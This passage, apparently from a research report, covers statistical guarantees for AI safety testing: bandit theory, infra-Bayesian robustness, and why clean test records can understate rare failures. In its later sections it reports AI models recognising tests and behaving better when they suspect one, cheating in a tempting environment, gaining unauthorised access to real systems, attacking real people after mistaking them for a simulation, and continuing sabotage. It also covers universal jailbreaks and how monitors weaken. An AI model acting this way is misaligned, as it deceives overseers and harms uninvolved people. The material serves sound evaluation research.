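The construction is extreme. With two sources, the first three low costs are 1/16, 1/65,536 and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Nishihara and colleagues caution that the theorem doesn't rule out better strategies in practice, since real training settings often have a "sweet spot" outside which the model does badly.

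### What an assumption about the tail buys

*Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2026; first published in 2014) gives a strategy that does keep up for sources with heavy tails. The learner wants the highest value, as when a security team looks for the network node with the largest burst of outgoing connections. Carpentier and Valko assume that a value from each source exceeds x with probability close to C × x^(−α), where α is above 1 and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The true probability must differ from this formula by at most a constant times x^(−α(1+β)).

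The expected highest value in n rounds is then about (nC)^(1/α) × Γ(1 − 1/α), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The table shows this value for two invented sources.

| | Source X | Source Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exceeding x | 1/x² | 10,000/x⁴ |
| Mean | 2 | 13 |
| Expected highest of 1,000 | 56 | 69 |
| Expected highest of 1 million | 1,800 | 390 |

A learner who compared averages would choose Y, but X is better if there are more than about 2,300 rounds. Carpentier and Valko's strategy, ExtremeHunter, tries every source several times to estimate each source's C and α. It then estimates, optimistically, the highest value each source would give over all n rounds, uses the source with the highest estimate, and updates the estimates after every result. As n grows, the strategy's expected highest value falls short of the best source's by a negligible fraction.

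The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to this strategy because moderately high results also give information about C and α, and therefore about results too rare to have appeared. Extreme value models likewise assume that moderately high results are informative about rarer, more extreme ones. The learner also has to know a positive lower bound on β, which it can't learn from the data.

Later algorithms need weaker assumptions. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann, 2022) mainly assumes that one source eventually dominates, meaning that above some value it exceeds every level at least C times as often as any other source, for some C greater than 1. This excludes the sources in the impossibility proof, where the lead can keep changing. A single lucky result can decide a comparison of maxima, so the learner splits each source's results into batches and compares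 the medians of the batch maxima. Once the batches are large enough, the chance of choosing the wrong source falls exponentially with the number of batches. For 10,000 rounds, the recommended settings give about 85 batches of nine, or nearly 800 trials per source. But the number of rounds needed for the guarantee to hold depends on the unknown distributions.

*Put CASH on Bandits* (Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger, 2025) studies outcomes with a ceiling. The task is to choose among types of machine learning model, where each trial tests one setting of one type. On four standard benchmarks, results clustered near the best score each type can reach. The chance of a result within ε of that score was at least L × ε, with L mostly above 1. The paper's algorithm adds a bonus of (c × ln t / n)² to each type's best score so far, where t is the current round, n is the number of trials of that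 type and c is a constant. It then tries the type with the highest total. The number of times it tries inferior types grows more slowly than the total number of trials.

Rezaei Balef and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem doesn't apply here because it relies on distributions with unrealistic values of L. That is a fair reading of their benchmarks, but the learner can't confirm L from the trials alone.

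*Improving Monte Carlo Tree Search for Symbolic Regression* (2025) studies a search for formulas that fit data. It makes the stronger assumption that each source has a ceiling b and gives a result within ε of b with probability (ε/b)ᵃ. As before, a larger exponent a means that the best result approaches the ceiling more slowly.

### The worst case as the lowest expected reward

In another branch of bandit theory, the "worst case" is the probability distribution with the lowest expected reward, rather than a single outcome. The learner considers a credal set of distributions, which is closed and convex, meaning that it contains its own boundary and every mixture of its members. The set represents uncertainty that the learner can't or won't express as a single distribution.

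Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a simple example with two options, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of a 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7 for option 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for option 2. An unknown and possibly hostile process chooses both probabilities afresh in every round. Always picking option 2 guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round, while always picking option 1 guarantees only 0.3. If these ranges are all the learner knows, a long run of good results from option 1 is no reason to switch to it, because the process could lower option 1's probability at any time.

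This way of choosing is central to infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy helped to develop. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2025) applies it to learners who don't know the credal sets in advance. Later papers call these problems robust bandits. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every option, and one hypothesis in a known class is true. In each round, the learner picks an option, and an adversary then picks any distribution from that option's true credal set. The adversary's choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.

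Let V be the highest expected reward per round that any single option guarantees under the true hypothesis. The regret over T rounds is T × V minus the learner's expected total reward when the adversary behaves in the most damaging way.

### How a learner can secure the guaranteed value

The learner doesn't have to find out which distribution is worst. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a short proof for a finite number of options. The learner usually plays the option with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often, but never stops trying them. Some option guarantees V, so its long-run average can't stay below V, whatever the adversary does. If the current option's average falls below that option's average, the learner switches. The adversary can make another option look attractive only by giving the learner high rewards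 for playing it.

Suppose option 2 has averaged a reward of 0.4 per round, and the adversary makes option 1 average 0.7 for 1,000 rounds. The learner now prefers option 1, so the adversary cuts its expected reward to 0.3. After about 3,000 more rounds, option 1's average has fallen to 0.4 and the learner abandons it. The adversary has kept the learner on option 1 for about 4,000 rounds, but the learner has still averaged 0.4.

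Option 2 might have given a reward of 0.8 during those last 3,000 rounds, so in hindsight the learner could have done much better. Kosoy's definition doesn't count this as regret. One reason is that the adversary chooses a distribution only for the option the learner picks, so the rewards from the other options are undefined. Another is that a stricter standard can be unattainable. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a family of multi-step problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

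The weaker standard still favours learning. Appel and Kosoy point out that if the real environment satisfies several hypotheses in the class, a learner with low regret on all of them does about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. If the class includes both "option 2 yields at least 0.4" and "option 2 yields at least 0.6", and both are true, the learner's average reward has to approach 0.6 or more.

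### How fast regret can shrink, and at what computing cost

Kosoy proves that, for a large class of problems, regret over T rounds grows no faster than about √T, ignoring constants and logarithms. At that rate, regret is about 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. In these problems, the number of options can be infinite, and a small change in the learner's choice can cause a large change in the outcome.

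In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets the timing of traffic lights at two crossings every day. The residents of one district make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but how they split them between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. The algorithm can learn the average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the road that crosses their routes. It doesn't need to predict the split, because it is compared with the best fixed timing under the worst possible split. The proof requires each credal set to be defined by linear equations on average outcomes. The algorithm also benefits from seeing the traffic itself. Kosoy notes that regret bounds are often poor when each hypothesis only sets a limit on the expected reward.

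Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to tasks with several steps. Their bound grows with the square root of the number of attempts, while the bound in earlier work grew with the 2/3 power. They don't address how long the calculations take.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case with a practical running time. Their simpler algorithm keeps a record of the average outcomes it treats as possible, picks the option with the best guaranteed reward under that record, and plays it for a block of n rounds. If the block's average outcome fits the record, the reward per round was at most about 1/√n below V. If not, the algorithm expands the record, which can happen only about ln n times. The algorithm may never discover some of the adversary's possible moves, but moves the adversary never makes don't reduce its reward.

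This algorithm has a regret of about T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a version that reduces the regret to about √T by ending a block early when outcomes stray too far from the record. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

The result requires both the options and the possible outcomes to form balls, which can have any finite dimension. If the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent), or the options form a general shape with flat faces, finding the option with the best guarantee is NP-hard, even for someone who knows the true hypothesis.

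### An agent that expects a trap

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agents and gave them a choice between two options. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the option that gives this reward more often also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent considers both safe and risky worlds possible and judges each option by the worse of the two. The Bayesian agents instead start with a probability that the world is risky and maximise their expected reward.

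| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 1% | 65% | 610 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, starting at 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right starting belief, and far better than one with the wrong belief. In mostly safe worlds, it gave up nearly all the extra reward from the better option. The regret figures imply runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent picks the trapped option. The median regret of 9.6 in risky worlds equals the regret from picking the trapped option once. The agent has to try the options to learn which one gives more reward, and therefore which one may be trapped, so it can't avoid every catastrophe.

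### Why a guaranteed expectation is not a ceiling

Suppose every distribution in a credal set has a mean severity of at most 0.001. The set can still contain a distribution with severity 1 on one use in 1,000 and 0 on the rest, so this bound on the mean doesn't rule out the most severe outcomes. If a credal set instead contains a distribution that always gives severity 1, the highest expected severity is 1 and the guarantee is trivial. A useful limit on single outcomes requires a hypothesis that rules out the severe ones.

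Giving catastrophes a very large negative reward only partly helps. In the trap experiment, no ordinary reward is above 1, so if the expected reward is at least 0.3 per round, the chance of catastrophe is below 0.07% per round. Over 100 rounds, the chance of at least one catastrophe can still be almost 7%.

According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an agent with low regret can still keep taking a needlessly harmful action after one particular pattern of good and bad events. This flaw hardly affects the agent's worst-case score, because an adversary able to produce that pattern could do more harm by making every event bad. The post describes the general guarantees proved so far as "pretty weak", though better than those of classical theory.

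These guarantees also require that the learner can recover from its mistakes. Suppose one first move leads to the best reward forever, the other leads to the worst reward forever, and there are two hypotheses about which is which. No strategy has low regret under both hypotheses, because the learner can find out which one is true only by making a move it can't undo.

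## When the tests are not a random sample of use

The guarantees based on test results assume that the tests are an independent sample of future uses and that the tester scores every result correctly. In practice, users change what they ask for, some of them want the system to fail, judges miss failures, and AI models sometimes detect tests. Small departures from these assumptions usually do little harm to a guarantee about the average, but they can make a bound on rare failures many times too low.

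### When use changes after testing

If a share s of uses moves to new inputs, the mean of a score from 0 to 1 changes by at most s, as with unseen failures. For example, if tests have put a system's mean severity between 0.077 and 0.163, and 1% of uses then move to new inputs, the mean is still between 0.067 and 0.173.

The failure probability is the mean of a score that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so it also rises by at most s. But a rise of 1 percentage point is large compared with 0.3%, the bound from 1,000 tests without a failure. If the system always fails on the new inputs, its failure probability can reach 1.3%, more than four times the tested bound. For System B, the same change would multiply the failure probability by about 1,000.

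The tester can limit the effect of a change in use by showing that no kind of use will become more than c times as common as it was in testing. The failure probability then rises at most c-fold, so with c = 2 the bound of 0.3% becomes 0.6%. Mean severity can rise at most to the tail average at share 1/c, because in the worst case the most severe 1/c of uses become c times as common and make up all use. With c = 100, System B's mean severity could rise from 0.00001 to 0.001, the average of its worst 1% of uses. No such limit applies to uses that didn't exist during testing, such as those of a new feature.

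### When users try to cause failures

Suppose System B fails whenever a request contains a certain phrase, which appears in 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests. An attacker who knows the phrase can cause a failure every time. An attacker's chance of success depends on the highest query risk among the requests they can find, which can be high however rare failures are in ordinary use.

A few attackers can also cause most of the failures. If 1 in 1,000 uses is an attack and half of the attacks succeed, attacks cause 500 failures in a million uses, while System B's ordinary users cause about ten. The attacks raise mean severity by only 0.0005.

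The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a way past the safeguards of every AI system it tested, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. That time measures the effort needed to find an attack, and more effort may put some attackers off. Once someone has published a jailbreak, though, the next attacker can use it with almost no effort.

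### When the judge misses failures

If a judge catches each failure with probability 80%, a system with failure probability p produces a detected failure in a fraction 0.8p of tests. If the judge detects no failures in 1,000 tests, we can say with 95% confidence that 0.8p is at most 0.299%, so p is at most 0.37%.

The tester usually has to estimate the 80% as well. Suppose the judge caught 80 of 100 known failures. To keep 95% confidence overall, the tester can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each of the two estimates. The judge's catch rate is then at least 71% and the rate of detected failures is at most 0.37%, so p is at most 0.37% / 0.71, or about 0.52%.

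This calculation also assumes that the 100 known failures resemble the ones the system would produce. If the judge catches every obvious failure but no subtle ones, a system whose failures are all subtle will show no failures in the tests, however often it fails. By contrast, a judge whose scores are off by 0.01 on average can shift the mean by at most 0.01.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, and found three. Anthropic had overlooked a set of records that contained a fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million records, using a filter to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. This scan found the same four cases and no others as severe.

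Finding all four cases again is some evidence that the wider scan works. If the four were a random sample, a scan that catches 47% of such cases would have a 5% chance of finding them all, so the result is consistent with a scan that misses about half. The evidence is even weaker because Anthropic already knew about the four cases when it widened the search.

### When the tests resemble one another

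Suppose a tester writes 100 requests and makes ten near-identical versions of each. If all the versions of a request pass or fail together, the 1,000 results give only as much information as 100 independent ones. If all of them pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 2.95% instead of 0.3%. Hoeffding's margin for the mean grows from 0.043 to 0.136.

Often the versions agree only some of the time. For averages, statisticians estimate the effective number of tests as

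n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 tests count as about 182. A clean record gives no estimate of ρ, because all the results are the same, so the safe choice is to count each group of versions as one test.

Tests that look different can also share a hidden condition. Suppose a program always fails on one in 20 server configurations, and the tester runs all 1,000 tests on a single configuration picked at random. The program fails in 5% of uses but has a 95% chance of passing every test, the same chance as if the tester had run only one. Anthropic's four incidents also shared a condition. They all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left it connected. More tests without that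 error would have revealed little about what Claude does when it mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

### When a model recognises the tests

An AI model can sometimes tell from an artificial scenario that it is being tested. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anthropic also found that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. The company says this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

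A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior. But suppose a model behaves perfectly in the 96% of tests where it suspects one, and behaves as it would in real use in the other 4%. The tests are then equivalent to using a judge that catches only 4% of failures, so 1,000 clean results bound the failure probability in real use at 7.5% instead of 0.3%.

Anthropic has some evidence on how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity during automated audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour,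 or whether it makes the model look better or worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), written for earlier models, lists as a limitation that test recognition may be more common than the company believes. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports the same problem in Chinese models, where the rate rose within a few months from near zero to close to that of their US counterparts.

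A model can look safer than it is if it recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line to the prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The results took a couple of days to produce, and peralice calls them very tentative.

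*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found, by contrast, that all six models it studied did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than on similar decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or restriction. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's real purpose and telling it a wrong one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

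A model may also do harm because it mistakes a real situation for a simulated one. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low after incidents in cybersecurity tests came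 to light.

### Why more tests of the same kind don't help

More tests reduce the error that comes from chance, but not the error that comes from testing the wrong cases or scoring them wrongly. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after a series of tests with no failures.

| Problem | 1,000 clean tests | 1 million clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30% | 0.0003% |
| Judge catches 80% of failures | 0.37% | 0.0004% |
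| Ten identical versions of each test | 2.95% | 0.003% |
| Model behaves perfectly in the 96% of tests it recognises | 7.5% | 0.0075% |
| 1% of uses are of a new kind | 1.30% | 1.0003% |
| Model behaves perfectly in tests and recognises all of them | 100% | 100% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, more tests lower the bound, but only because the tester knows the size of the problem and knows that every kind of failure has some chance of showing up. A tester who can't rule out the situation in the last row has no useful bound, no matter how many tests they run.

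AISI tested whether models acting as research assistants would continue a sabotage attempt already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI warns that these results should be read cautiously because models increasingly recognise tests and the tests cover only a limited range of bad behaviour. Opus 4.7 may be less inclined to sabotage, or it may be better at recognising the test, and repeating the test wouldn't show which.

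### Making tests more like real use

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulations that replay recent conversations, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. Replaying conversations gives the tester a sample of real requests. If that sample is drawn independently from last month's traffic and the judge is reliable, the rule of three bounds the failure rate on last month's traffic. To bound next month's rate, the developer has to add the share of uses that might change.

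Where no real traffic exists, testers can make artificial scenarios more realistic. AISI built a tool that simulates the environments in which developers deploy models. AISI also measures how well models can tell tests from real deployment (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

Measurements of how well a model can tell tests from real use could, in principle, support a guarantee. If no method can flag tests more than one percentage point more often than it flags real uses, the model's failure probabilities in the two settings can differ by at most one percentage point. Otherwise, the failures themselves could be used to tell the settings apart more reliably than that. But a model that does badly at spotting tests may be hiding its ability, so the measurement gives only a lower limit on how well it could spot them.

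### Watching the system after release

Monitoring covers the inputs people actually send, including new and hostile ones. If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen uses from one day and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of that day's uses failed, provided they missed nothing. This bound doesn't depend on any earlier test, but it applies to harm that has already happened.

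A monitor that blocks 80% of failures before they take effect cuts the rate of harm to a fifth, but that percentage may decline. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening, some faster than expected. Developers also commonly use one language model to monitor another, and the two may share blind spots, as separately written programs did in the experiments on flight software.

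### Releasing in stages

A developer can start by releasing a system to a few users and withdraw it at the first detected failure. Suppose monitoring catches each failure with probability at least 80%, whatever has happened before, and the developer always withdraws the system before the next failure. The expected number of failures is then at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. This bound doesn't depend on how users choose their inputs, so it holds even if use changes or attackers choose the inputs. It doesn't limit how severe the failures are, and even the first could be disastrous.

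Small early stages help because failures can continue until the developer notices them. If that takes a day, System B causes an average of 0.1 failures in that time with 10,000 daily uses, but 100 with 10 million.

If the early users of a system differ from the later ones, an early stage of release without problems is only weak evidence about later stages. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a release in tiers. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Vetted organisations are less likely to attack the safeguards, so a good record among them wouldn't show what would happen if anyone could use Mythos.

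### Bounding the harm of each action

Another approach is to estimate the risk of each action just before the system takes it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a set of theories of the world and assume that one of them is true. Nobody knows which one, but the highest chance of harm that any of them predicts can't be lower than the true chance. The method ignores theories that the data have made very implausible, so that absurd ones don't determine the estimate.

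Each theory starts with a prior probability, and the program updates it as observations arrive. At each step, the method does the following:

1. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
2. Keep every theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and the theories ranked above it.
3. Find the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory predicts for the proposed action.
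4. Reject the action if this exceeds a chosen limit.

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never dropped, and the bound holds for every action at every step. The proof uses the fact that when the true theory generates the data, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. The observations don't have to be independent. The bound holds in every context at once, so it also covers a user who picks the context to cause harm.

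Suppose 1,000 theories are equally likely at the start. For 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.00005. After many observations, three theories remain plausible.

| Theory | Probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9.99% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 40% |

The average prediction, weighted by probability, is about 0.3%, but the cautious bound is 40% because theory 3 is still just plausible enough to be included. A system that applies a 1% limit to the cautious bound would therefore reject the action, even though the action is probably safe.

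Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for independent observations. Its bound is the prediction of a single theory, the one with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. The bound is valid once there are enough observations, but the theorem doesn't specify how many are enough, so a developer can't use it to certify a system at any particular moment.

They tested both versions on an agent that chose among ten options for up to 25 steps. Higher rewards were better, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. The agent began with 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards. With α close to 0, the safeguard prevented nearly all explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires α to be below 0.00005, which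 makes the safeguard very cautious. With large values of α, the estimates were above the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of explosion, the estimates were usually too low.

Even a valid bound covers only one action at a time. Bengio and colleagues point out that if each action has a 10% chance of harm, the chance of harm within 25 actions is 93%.

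The guarantee holds only if the program gives the true theory a prior probability above zero. The program may also see only a record of harm, rather than the harm itself. As long as the record is correct, a theory that predicts real harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the method probably keeps both. The agent can then avoid tampering with the record, provided the theory that predicts real harm counts tampering as harmful.

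No one yet knows how to do these calculations efficiently for a large AI system. A developer would probably have to train a neural network to estimate the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit that network's errors.
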